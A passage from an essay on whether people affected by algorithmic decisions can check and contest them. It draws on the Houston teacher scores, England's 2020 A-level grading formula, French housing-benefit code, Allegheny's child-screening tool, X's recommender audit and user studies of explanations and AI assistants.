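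The federal court agreed in 2017 that the teachers' case could go to trial. Wrong data or a programming error could have affected a score, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. Even a known error was hard to fix, because each score depended on how other teachers' pupils had done. Correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's.

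That is a problem for any system that ranks people against each other. The cleaner can recompute her own score from three facts, but a Houston teacher would have needed the formula and the test results of thousands of other teachers' pupils. CK's expert had a smaller version of this problem when he asked for other people's scores. In such systems, a complete trace of one person's case contains a lot of information about others, so someone other than the decision subject may have to check it.

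The teachers also claimed that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. The court rejected this claim because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools that are rationally related to a legitimate aim. A teacher could therefore demand a way to check that the district had calculated her score correctly, but not a better reason for judging her by test results. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

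### When the method is a trade secret

The Houston court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that if a public body bases important decisions on a secret algorithm in a way that denies due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while letting the algorithm stay secret. The district then has to find a method it can defend.

Italy's Council of State was less sympathetic to suppliers. In a later judgment from 2019, it held that companies that provide tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The Spanish court did not have to decide whether suppliers accept this, because the state owned BOSCO. But under its reasoning, a supplier would have a better argument against disclosure than the ministry had, and the Canadian register shows that suppliers are common. To avoid this problem, a public body can demand disclosure before it signs the contract,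 when the supplier could still lose the deal by refusing.

None of this helps CK, because Dun & Bradstreet is a private company and no public body was deciding whether she could have a phone. In cases like hers, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this because authorities have to weigh the interests in each case, and secrecy can't justify refusing all information.

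The conflict may arise less often than companies suggest. A competitor would learn little from knowing that a credit agency considers age and address, but might learn a lot from the exact weights. An intelligible explanation usually needs to include only the factors, so a company can often explain the principles of its scoring and keep the formula secret.

However, CK needed more than the principles to detect a false explanation. She had already received information that seemed to contradict the assessment that lost her the contract. To find out what had happened, somebody had to compare the explanation with the calculation. If the calculation is secret, the EU court's compromise gives that job to a judge or a regulator. CK then depends on their willingness to look and on the experts who advise them, but they can see things that she can't, including other people's scores.

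## What happened when outsiders examined real systems?

A right to see how a system works does little good unless somebody uses it and can get something changed. Outsiders have examined systems behind school grades, a housing benefit, child protection and a social network, with very different results. Each account below covers what the operator disclosed, who followed the algorithm's steps, which assumption they found, and what changed.

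### England's A-level grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled A-level exams, which English students take at about 18, and promised students the grades they would most likely have got. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers in every subject for a grade for each student and a ranking of the class.

Ofqual published its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a long report released on results day, 13 August. It includes the formulas and a worked example for a class of 35. In the executive summary, Ofqual explains why it did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so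 students with cautious teachers would have lost out.

Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but calculated the grades from each school's past results. For every grade, the method used this formula:

P = c + r(q − p)

P is the predicted share of this year's class getting that grade or better in the subject, and c is the share of the school's earlier students who did. The terms q and p adjust for how able the class is. They are the shares predicted for this year's class and the earlier classes by a national table, which shows how students with similar results in their GCSE exams at 16 later did at A level. If this year's students did better at 16 than the earlier ones, q is higher than p and P rises. Some students have no GCSE record, so the formula multiplies this adjustment by r, the share of students who have one, in this year's class or the earlier classes, whichever is lower.

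Suppose a school has 12 history students this year and had 12 in each of the last three years. None of those 36 earlier students got an A*. This year's class did much better at age 16 than the earlier classes. Nine of the 12 have a GCSE record, as do nearly all the earlier students, so r is 0.75.

| Grade or better | Earlier students (c) | GCSE difference (q − p) | Prediction (P) | Students out of 12 |
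|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2 points | 1.5% | 0.2, rounded to 0 |
| A | 8.3% | 8 points | 14.3% | 1.7, rounded to 2 |
| B | 33.3% | 12 points | 42.3% | 5.1, rounded to 5 |
| C | 66.7% | 8 points | 72.7% | 8.7, rounded to 9 |
| D | 91.7% | 4 points | 94.7% | 11.4, rounded to 11 |
| E | 97.2% | 1 point | 98.0% | 11.8, rounded to 12 |

The teacher proposed one A*, two As, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. The method instead produces two As, three Bs, four Cs, two Ds and an E, assigned in the order of the teacher's ranking. The lowest-ranked student in each grade the teacher proposed therefore drops a grade, which affects five of the 12 students.

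One of them is the best student in the class. The formula predicts a fifth of an A* for the whole class, which rounds down to zero. Her own GCSE results hardly help her, because the method used them only to describe the class as a group. In its last steps, the method gave every student a notional mark and then moved the grade boundaries for the whole country to make the national results match the predictions. Her mark would be 579, and an A* starts at 600, so she would get her A* only if the national boundary fell by at least 21 marks.

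Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in this year's class and the total number in earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Below 15, the teachers' grades began to count, and in the smallest classes only the teachers' grades counted. With three years of past results and a steady number of students, the exception applied to schools with fewer than ten students a year in the subject. The harmonic mean for the history class is 2/(1/12 + 1/36), or 18, so the class was slightly too large for the exception.

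This exception had a good statistical reason, but it exempted some students from a correction applied to everyone else. Teachers' grades were generally too high, and Ofqual expected that relying on them in small classes would push results up. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students were more likely to benefit.

Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, but Ofqual reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because most of the students who lost out lost a single grade. Counting a one-grade difference as a near match is a value judgement, and a student whose university place depended on that grade would have disagreed with it. Ofqual had also tested the method on the 2019 results, and in 51 of 55 subjects it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real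 result. That test left out schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject and assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly.

Probably few of the protesters worked through the formula for notional marks. They didn't need to, because every student could compare their grade with the one they had expected, and the main assumption was easy to understand without the formula. It was that the results of a school's earlier students limit what its present students can achieve. The Finnish lender had made much the same assumption when it judged an applicant by other people's unpaid bills.

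The decision to award the teachers' grades after all came on 17 August, four days after results day, according to *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept their calculated grade if it was higher. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

### French housing benefit

More than 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefit, at a cost of about €18 billion a year. The rules are public but complicated, with six ways of calculating the benefit and four formulas. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, applies them with a program called CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997, and a newer one built with Oracle software.

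Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (*Règles, calcul et politique*, 2022) wanted to compare this software with the law. They dismissed the published code of CRISTAL as unreadable and unusable because it is written in COBOL, an old programming language, and depends on a separate software development tool. CNAF had not published the Oracle code. So they decided to write their own version of the program from the law.

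A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours to turn 106 pages of legal texts into 7,000 lines of code. Legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. They used Catala, a programming language designed for law, which let them put each passage of a legal text beside the code that carries it out, so that anyone who doubts a line of code can check it against the rule. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, describes a smaller exercise with French family benefits. That exercise revealed a mistake in OpenFisca, an existing program that calculates the benefits, and the mistake was corrected after the researchers reported it.

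People who have to write every line notice choices that a reader would miss. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the research paper on the housing-benefit project, sorts the unnoticed choices that developers made into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The application form, for example, asks for a date of conception. This is medical information, and Merigoux and colleagues think CNAF probably asks for it because it makes the calculation easier. If they are right, applicants have to tell a benefits office when they conceived a child because this was convenient for a programmer. That is a political choice about privacy, but it is easy to miss because it appears on the form as an ordinary date field.

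The researchers also interviewed ten ministry officials to find out who writes the rules. In the housing ministry, engineers write most of them, rather than lawyers, and the rules resemble technical standards more than matters for political debate. If CNAF reports that its software can't carry out a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The ministries that supervise CNAF have no access to its code and lack the expertise to inspect it. They set CNAF targets for improvement, but CNAF chooses the targets. An official account of the system would therefore come from people who cannot check it. However, this evidence comes mainly from the ministries, because CNAF's IT department gave the researchers few answers.

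The legal texts themselves contained mistakes. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another left out a whole table of figures. The researchers reported both, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. The researchers do not mention any change to the question about conception.

Rewriting a program from the law shows what the software ought to do, but only a comparison with CNAF's results could show whether the software does it. The method also needs a written rule, so it would work for BOSCO, which is supposed to follow a public decree, but it could not rebuild a learned model.

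### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone in Allegheny County reports that a child may be in danger, a staff member decides whether to send an investigator. The county's screening tool now shows staff a risk score, which a machine-learning model calculates from records of child welfare, mental health and disability services, homelessness, courts, jail and juvenile probation.

Pamuk calls the county's openness remarkable. The county released much of its data and explained how the designers had built the model and how staff used it. It also commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch staff at work. Few public bodies have disclosed nearly as much about a learned model.

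Academics and campaigners studied the material and came to different conclusions. Pamuk lists four studies:

- A 2022 paper by the tool's designers found that it had reduced racial bias.
- An evaluation that the county commissioned in 2019 found no significant racial bias.
- Cheng and others concluded in 2022 that the tool's predictions did contain racial disparities, which staff had reduced because they mistrusted the scores.
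- Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that the tool discriminates against poor people and families with a history in the child welfare system.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model's scores can be more unequal than the decisions staff make with them. The third finding is therefore compatible with the first two if the first two describe the whole process. Eubanks was concerned with poverty, which a study of race might miss. The reason for her concern is that a family that pays for private therapy will leave fewer records than one that relies on a public clinic.

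More research could settle some of this, but not whether using public services is a fair reason for suspicion, or whether the county should be judged by its scores or by its staff's decisions. Pamuk thinks the real failure was that the experts' disagreement over such questions never became a matter for democratic decision. The designers promoted the tool as more accurate and more equitable, which hardly anyone would oppose. In her view, nobody publicly defended the choices behind it, admitted what the county had traded off, or explained to the families most affected how screening had changed for them.

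Pamuk's account may be a little hard on the county, which had paid outsiders to look for problems. The American Civil Liberties Union probably could not have found the footnote about "trial and error" if the designers had not published it. Still, Pamuk reports no change to the tool as a result of this scrutiny. Her account, which mentions events in 2025, describes staff as still using the score.

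Families under investigation are also in a weak position to protest. Their cases are confidential, they don't all get their results on the same morning, and a parent who complains in public has to reveal that somebody reported her, whereas a student who lost a grade could show the results slip on camera.

### The code behind X's timeline

In 2023 and again in September 2025, the social network X published much of the code of the recommender system that chooses which posts users see. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown". The system makes decisions about authors as well as readers, because it determines how many people see their posts.

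In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested that promise on the 2025 release. The code runs to about 615,000 lines, far too many to read in full, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code that produced it. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then checked every claim about the code themselves.

They sorted the parts they reached into four classes. Parts in the first class are fully inspectable. In the second, the code shows the logic, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. In the third, the code only calls an outside service, so a reader can see that something makes a decision but not how. Parts in the fourth class appear in the code only as names.

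One example is a reply shown to someone who doesn't follow its author. The author has a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription.

| Step | What the code shows | Where the trace breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Find posts | About 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow | Which sources X has switched on |
| Discard some | Posts over 48 hours old, duplicates and posts already seen | It does not |
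| Add information | The author's checkmark, the viewer's interests and labels from X's language model, Grok | How outside services produce the information |
| Score the post | A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code adds them up using weights | The model and the weights |
| Lower the score | Multiply by 0.75 for a reply and again by 0.75 for a stranger's post | Whether X really uses 0.75 |
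| Filter again | Four filters can remove gore, adult content, spam and violence | What Grok counts as spam, and whether the filters are on |
| Build the timeline | Fixed positions for adverts and other items | The code behind a row of videos |

The multiplications are easy to follow and would cut the reply's score to about 56% of its starting value, but the starting value is unknown, so the final score is too. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the code that runs where a reader can't trace the calculation any further, and the most important decisions are made beyond those points.

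The scoring weights matter most to anyone who wants to debate the system's values. An analyst who studied the 2023 release found a document in a companion repository showing that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the post's author responded to it. Readers could see that X was rewarding arguments more than approval. The 2025 code contains 30 weights, all set to zero until X's servers supply the real values.

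Bekavac and Mayer did uncover some assumptions. The 2023 code multiplied authors' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else if the authors had a paid checkmark. These multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the scoring model still receives the checkmark as an input, and nobody outside X can measure its effect. They also found that Grok can label each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing to contradict this. The system can also record how many left-wing and right-wing posts each user has seen. This recording is off by default, but nobody can tell from the code whether X has turned it on.

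They nearly made the serious mistake of reporting problems in code that X had already abandoned. The release still contains this old code, with 36 references to missing settings, and they avoided the mistake only by checking whether the live system could reach it. A journalist searching the files for something scandalous might easily make the same mistake.

It is hard to say what outside scrutiny changed. The multipliers for paying authors disappeared between the two releases, but Bekavac and Mayer do not attribute this to outside pressure. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the checkmark's design was deceptive, but its decision did not concern ranking. The audit's most practical product is a list of what to request next, such as the real weights and the instructions given to Grok. Researchers approved under the EU's Digital Services Act can request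 data that X has not published, and the list matches each question to the files that would answer it. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system, which the audit does not cover.

### Why only some of the cases led to change

Outsiders succeeded perhaps because the rule was simple, people could see the harm, organised groups could interpret the material, and officials were under pressure.

| | Simple rule | Visible harm | Organised intermediaries | Pressure on officials | Reported change |
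|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A levels | The main idea, yes | Yes, on a single day | Not essential | Very strong | New grades within four days |
| Housing benefit | No, but a written one | Hardly any | A small research team | Little | Two errors in the rules corrected |
| Allegheny | No | Scattered and confidential | Academics and campaigners | Weak | None |
| X | Partly | Hard to detect | Two researchers | A regulator, on other matters | None clearly due to scrutiny |

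The table suggests that visible harm and pressure mattered most, but it can't establish that. The A-level case had a simple idea, visible harm and strong pressure, so nobody can tell which was decisive. Four cases would be too few even in a random sample, and these are cases that researchers found interesting enough to write about. Systems that outsiders examined without finding anything, or that officials quietly fixed, are less likely to be included.

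A single case can still disprove a claim that some condition is sufficient or necessary for change. Allegheny had many expert intermediaries and an unusually open authority, so those two conditions are not enough to produce change. The French researchers got two corrections without visible harm or any protest, so change does not always require either. But correcting a misprint takes a ministry almost no effort and concedes no point of principle. The same researchers do not report any success with the question about conception, which would have required CNAF to change its form and perhaps its software. Civio's fight over BOSCO also shows that organised outsiders can have clear evidence of harm and still wait years.

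Another advantage in the A-level case was that ministers had a complete replacement ready, because teachers had already supplied a grade for every student. If the only alternative had been to hold the exams after all, the same protests might have ended in a promise to do better next year. In Allegheny, people who reject the score have to argue for going back to staff judgement alone, which has its own record of mistakes and prejudice.

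### Testing Pamuk's reading of the A-level case

Pamuk believes that what worked in the A-level case was a system-level justification, an official defence of the whole design. She accepts that publishing the variables and their weights was somewhat useful, for example by revealing that the number of students a school entered had affected grades. But she thinks people could judge the system only because the government connected its goals, such as limiting grade inflation, to the schools that lost out.

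The order of events makes this less certain. Ofqual consulted the public on the method's aims before it calculated any grades, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. It then announced that a school's past results would count for more than its teachers' grades, and that the method would ignore any upward trend in a school's results, which was bad news for students at improving schools. An official defence of the design was therefore available well before August. Respondents to a consultation are not typical of the public, and agreeing with an aim is not the same as agreeing with a formula. Even so, the outcry came only when students saw their grades.

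The protesters also relied on details of the method. Ofqual correctly defended the exception for small classes as a statistical necessity. To argue that the exception favoured private schools, protesters had to know that it existed, roughly where the cut-off lay, and that it let optimistic grades through. These facts about the steps of the calculation don't show unfairness by themselves, since one also has to know which schools have small classes and how their results compared with everyone else's.

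Pamuk is right about the standard that people applied. They objected to how Ofqual's formula distributed grades between schools, which no student could have learned from her own result. Hardly anyone complained that Ofqual had misapplied the formula. Allegheny also fits Pamuk's view, because the county published a great deal of technical material and, she argues, never defended its choices in public. But the two cases differ in so many other ways that comparing them gives her view only weak support.

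A proper test would compare an authority that published only its reasons with one that published only its method, but Ofqual published both in the same report. If it had released only its reasons, students would have read that the method was fair to every school, that the regulator had found no evidence of bias, and that nearly all grades were within one grade of the teacher's. The best student in the history class would not have learned that an A* was out of her reach before her teacher had ranked anyone, unless the national boundary shifted.

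## Can people without technical training follow and use the steps?

Students could object to their A-level grades without following the formula, but the cleaner in the fictional city has no expected result to compare her inspection with. If she wants to object, she has to learn something from the steps themselves.

Researchers who study whether people can follow and use the steps have measured four outcomes. The cleaner understands the points table if she can predict what it will do, for example that missing one appointment would raise her score from 3 to 5. She detects an error if she notices that the computer has added up her points wrongly. She may also judge whether the system is fair, or whether she trusts it. She contests the decision if she takes an objection to someone who can change it. These outcomes do not always occur together. She could understand the table but overlook a mistake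 in her own score, or contest the inspection without understanding the table.

### Predicting what an algorithm will do

In August 2018, Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested how well 199 American adults could learn to predict an algorithm's decisions (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019). They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 70% of the participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

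The algorithm sorted fictional applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using a weighted sum of 15 facts about each applicant. The city's points table does much the same with three facts. One group of participants saw only a list of the facts. The other four groups each used a different version of an interface. Two versions showed the calculation as a bar chart of what each fact contributed, and two hid it. In each pair, one version let participants change an applicant's details and watch the result, while the other showed only fixed examples.

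Everyone then answered 12 questions, with a bonus for correct answers. In one, participants had to say whether a better verbal or a better quantitative test score would help an applicant more. For some questions, the researchers hid the names of the facts involved so that participants could not rely on the assumption that good marks help.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
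|---|---|---|
| A list of the facts | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples, calculation shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable details, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable details, calculation shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Seeing the calculation helped people, but being able to change the details helped about twice as much. This supports the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have. Changing the details also took longer, and even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong.

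The paper's sample questions offer two to four answers each, so guessing might earn three to six points. The people who saw only a list may therefore have learned almost nothing about how the algorithm worked. Letters like the American credit refusal may teach their readers just as little, because they can name a factor without explaining how it counted.

Participants with a university degree did somewhat better, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the interfaces helped educated people more than others. This is encouraging for public walk-throughs, although with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who saw the calculation scored higher but didn't feel they understood the algorithm any better. The researchers suspect the chart made them aware of how complicated the algorithm was.

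The questions tested only whether people could tell what the algorithm would do. Nobody had to decide whether it had treated an applicant wrongly or given a fact the wrong weight.

### Spotting the algorithm's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Different groups used versions that behaved alike, but some versions used two facts about each apartment and others used eight, and only some showed their calculation.

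People who saw how a model calculated its output from two facts were better at predicting that output, but they did not follow the model's advice more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

The 2021 result is a problem for the idea that following the steps lets people question them. A resident busy checking that 2 plus 1 makes 3 might not ask whether the result makes sense. However, the participants were judging strangers' apartments. The cleaner knows whether she moved in the spring, so she should notice a false entry in her own trace much more easily than a participant would notice a mispriced apartment. She doesn't have this advantage when the mistake is in the rule. None of the later studies below tested whether people would find a planted mistake, so they do not show how far the 2021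 result applies to people checking decisions about themselves.

### Trust and fairness

Trust in the admissions algorithm was about the same in all five groups of the 2018 experiment. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision, or thought it would ignore exceptional circumstances. Showing the calculation more clearly doesn't address either concern. One participant had a sensible reason for distrust that came from looking at what the algorithm counted. This participant complained that the unnamed facts had "a lot of weight" and that it was impossible to trust the algorithm fully without knowing what they were.

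In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) report similar concerns from 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers, from Google and the market research firm Ipsos, held five three-hour workshops on imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. Participants thought AI would apply rigid criteria and perform mechanical tasks well, but would be largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. A points table doesn't allow this, however well people understand it, unless an official can make exceptions.

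In a later crowdsourced experiment, reported in Yurrita Semperena's *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), explanations and the chance to appeal both improved people's views of how fairly they had been informed and treated. This improvement is not necessarily good, because if the fictional city's rule is unfair, an explanation that reassures the cleaner makes her less likely to object to it.

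For a debate about normative assumptions, it matters more whether explanations lead people to question the system. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues review earlier research and find mixed evidence on this. In what appears to be the same crowdsourced experiment, explanations alone did not prompt participants to question the decision-making process as a whole. In another study, counterfactual explanations did lead people to challenge the system, by revealing inconsistencies in it. This result poses a problem for critics such as Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, who say that these explanations treat people as interested only in their own cases. Someone who learns that a trivial change would have reversed a decision may also start to question decisions about other people.

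### What people would contest

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers, to find out what people would want to challenge and what they would need to know. They chose seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high. Nine had their rental in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest in four other countries.

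The interviews concerned a system that Amsterdam had planned but never used as of January 2024. When someone reported a suspected illegal rental, a model would estimate how likely the suspicion was to be true, and officials would decide whether to investigate. Each participant received an imitation letter from their own city warning that they were renting out their home illegally and could be fined up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then received an information sheet with a SHAP explanation of the decision. The home's street added 3.87 to the risk value, whether the reporter was anonymous added 2.5, and the floor area added 0.63.

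All 21 people most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the SHAP explanation did not show this. They wanted to know what they had done wrong and how to fix it. One person, who did not find "these numbers" useful, said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Most people's other questions depended on how much they knew about AI.

| Participants | What they wanted to know | What they would contest |
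|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge of AI | Why the system flagged them | The decision, the lack of proof, the policy behind it and the legality of using AI |
| Medium knowledge, or high knowledge without experience of AI fairness | Also which data the system used | Also bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| High knowledge and experience of AI fairness | Also how the model worked and how developers built it | Also the weights, the choice of factors and the development process |

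The table shows tendencies, and some individuals wanted more or less than others in their group. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use that information in an objection. People with technical backgrounds were curious about the system, but even they were unsure what to do with the information. The participants most willing to question the weights had professional experience of fairness in AI, but the study lists only two such people.

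The explanation showed that living on a certain street made the system much more likely to treat a person as suspicious. The Finnish tribunal had rejected place of residence as a factor in credit scoring, but few of the interviewees seem to have seen the weights as open to challenge. This counts against the claim that following the steps reveals the normative assumptions in them. The wording "We suspect you partly because of other homes in your street" might have led more interviewees to object than "Street code +3.87".

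The people who knew least about AI still had good objections. They didn't need to read a model's weights to ask what the proof was, whether the policy was right, and whether the city was allowed to use AI at all. These questions are about justification, so they support Pamuk's view that the public can judge a system without knowing its technical details.

The imaginary accusation also affected what participants questioned. Some began to doubt the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out their home. Those who imagined having a licence could show it. The cleaner is in a harder position than either group, because the city's records about her are correct and she has no document to refute the suspicion.

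Schmude and colleagues asked 14 experts on AI regulation to advise a fictional welfare recipient flagged by a real French fraud-detection model. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts distinguished descriptive explanations from normative ones, which is close to the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. They also stressed that neither explanations nor ways of contesting are effective if the policy behind the system is flawed. Their advice is useful to agencies, but it doesn't show what a welfare recipient could do without an expert.

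*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that even people who understood the steps perfectly would not have enough evidence to contest a decision. The cleaner, for example, would still need the city's inspection figures.

### A readable model that applicants never saw

All the participants so far were judging imaginary decisions or other people's. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied people who were dealing with real ones. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The algorithm can find simple applications eligible automatically, but only an officer can refuse one. (It is separate from Chinook, the tool that researchers could not find in Canada's AI register.)

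This model looks like one that people could follow step by step, because it is a decision tree. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The department's published impact assessment also describes the algorithm as not difficult to interpret. However, the assessment gives little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it sorts applications. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer.

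The researchers compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups about visitor visas, which contained roughly 160 posts (about 5% of the total).

The applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's experience. One person described a friend whose transit visa application had failed because of his finances. The friend was going to spend about four hours in Canada and had reported C$1,500 for the stay, and the person asked, "Is this not enough?" People replying to posts about refusals advised applicants to show that they owned property or to include a letter from their employer approving their leave. Others asked whether holding an American visa would speed up processing, or compared their waiting times with the official average.

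Reddit users who post about their visas are not typical of all applicants, and the researchers could not recover deleted posts. The study also can't show whether applicants can follow a decision tree, because nobody had given them this one. The tree might not have explained the refusal involving the C$1,500, because an officer made that decision and, according to the impact assessment, officers do not know the tree's rules either. To explain the refusal, the department would have had to publish how officers decide what counts as enough money.

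The study shows that a model can be readable for its reviewers while the people it affects have to guess. Das and colleagues point out that when people rely on forums to guess, those with unusual circumstances find less useful advice. They also warn that applicants who tailor their answers to rumoured criteria may cause extra checks, and so longer delays for everyone.

### Journalists, advisers and fellow sufferers

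If most people cannot or will not follow the steps, somebody else could do it for them. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study by the research firm BritainThinks for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, suggests that the British public expects this. BritainThinks recruited 36 people from a wide range of backgrounds, and 32 completed the study in April and May 2021. They took part in an online forum and three rounds of video discussions about algorithms in parking enforcement, recruitment and policing.

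Hardly any of the participants had known that public bodies used algorithms, although a few remembered the one used for A-level grades. After several weeks, they thought all information about such systems should be public, but they did not expect to read it unless they had a problem. They expected journalists and researchers to examine it on their behalf and raise any concerns. When they helped rank ten types of information, a description of the algorithm and its purpose came first and the technical details last.

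These were expectations about information that nobody had yet needed, so they may be a poor guide to what people do after a refusal. Still, they suggest that an authority publishing a walk-through should give the people affected a short notice explaining what the algorithm does, why the authority uses it and whom to ask, and make the full record available to anyone who wants to check it. BritainThinks concluded that just putting information on a website would have little effect on public knowledge, because few people would know to look for it.

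Many of the holiday landlords in the Delft interviews also wanted help from someone with both legal and technical knowledge. One asked for a third party who was "equally informed but who did not build the system". Some preferred to join others who had received the same letter. One said they would not start by trying to discredit the system if they were the only person affected, but might do so as part of a group.

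A group can also find patterns that no individual trace shows. If 50 benefit recipients compared their inspections and 40 had irregular income, they would have a reason to ask the city for its figures. They could not calculate the rate of mistaken inspections themselves, because people who were never inspected would be unlikely to join.

Relying on such help makes people dependent on experts with their own interests, which Pamuk warns about. These experts can mislead the public by telling only part of the truth, and can steer people's reactions. Pamuk accepts that people may still be better able to contest a transparent system than a completely secret one.

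The landlord who wanted someone "who did not build the system" had evidently thought of the same problem. The Finnish ombudsman, Civio and the two researchers who audited X's code are intermediaries of this kind, since they did not work for the organisations they examined. Depending on such experts is less worrying because other experts can check them and the system's owner does not pay them. In Allegheny, experts with different loyalties contradicted one another in public. Their disagreement makes it hard for any one of them to control what people hear, but it leaves a parent without an easy way to decide whom to believe.

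Pamuk's objection is therefore strongest where the only people able to interpret a system are those who sell it. A public body can make that less likely by choosing a simpler model and giving outsiders access to its records. The interviews and discussions show that people want intermediaries, but none of the studies tested whether people with an adviser find more errors or win more objections than people without one. Good advisers are also scarce, and someone on a low wage may not be able to pay for one.

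### AI assistants

An AI assistant would be much cheaper than a human adviser. The most relevant recent test is of a tool for reading laws, a task that raises some of the same difficulties as reading a trace. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people search 3,653 government documents about AI, ask questions about them and draft changes. Each answer includes citations that link to the relevant passage.

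The researchers observed 24 people aged 18 to 24, most of whom used AI often but rarely read policy documents. Each participant studied two American bills, one about hiring software in public bodies and one about chatbots that handle health information. They read each bill for three minutes without the assistant, then explored it with the assistant for nine. The researchers then hid the assistant and gave them seven minutes to answer questions aloud, including what they would change in the bill. For one of the bills, participants could also ask for explanations from particular viewpoints, such as a civilian's or a developer's.

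Most of the changes participants proposed were requests for precision. One wanted to know whether "AI" in the hiring bill meant machine learning or ChatGPT. Another asked what would happen to certain data after the 60 days that the chatbot bill required companies to keep it. Others asked who would make sure employers obeyed. These are good questions, similar to asking the fictional city whether a "recent" move means within six months or within 180 days.

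However, the assistant influenced what people asked. The participant who wondered about the 60 days had first followed a question the assistant suggested. Participants also trusted answers because they came with citations, but rarely opened the citations. One described them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then admitted not having checked any.

The study does not show that the assistant closed the gap in skill. Every participant used it for both bills, so there was no comparison with unaided readers. The researchers also did not score how well anyone understood the bills. The participants were young, had no personal stake in the bills, and were not trying to overturn a decision.

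In a separate technical test of 356 questions about the documents, the system retrieved on average 83.0% of the passages needed for an answer, compared with 80.5% for the best standard search method. If a missing passage contains an exception, a well-cited answer could still mislead someone about their rights. The test originally had 360 questions, but the content filter of the company supplying the AI model blocked four, all about public law. Four is a small number, but this is a new version of Pamuk's problem, because the company became an intermediary with the power to decide which questions about the law people could ask, and those people have no obvious way to hold it to account.

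How much this matters depends on whether people can check what the assistant tells them. The cleaner could ask an assistant to explain her trace, add up her points and draft a letter of objection. She could check every statement against three facts about her own life and a short table. If the city used the neural network instead, the assistant could summarise 282 pages of multiplications in a paragraph, but she could not check the summary. Assistants are therefore safest to use when the steps are already simple. For complex systems, where people need help most, independent experts would have to test the assistant's explanations before people relied on them.

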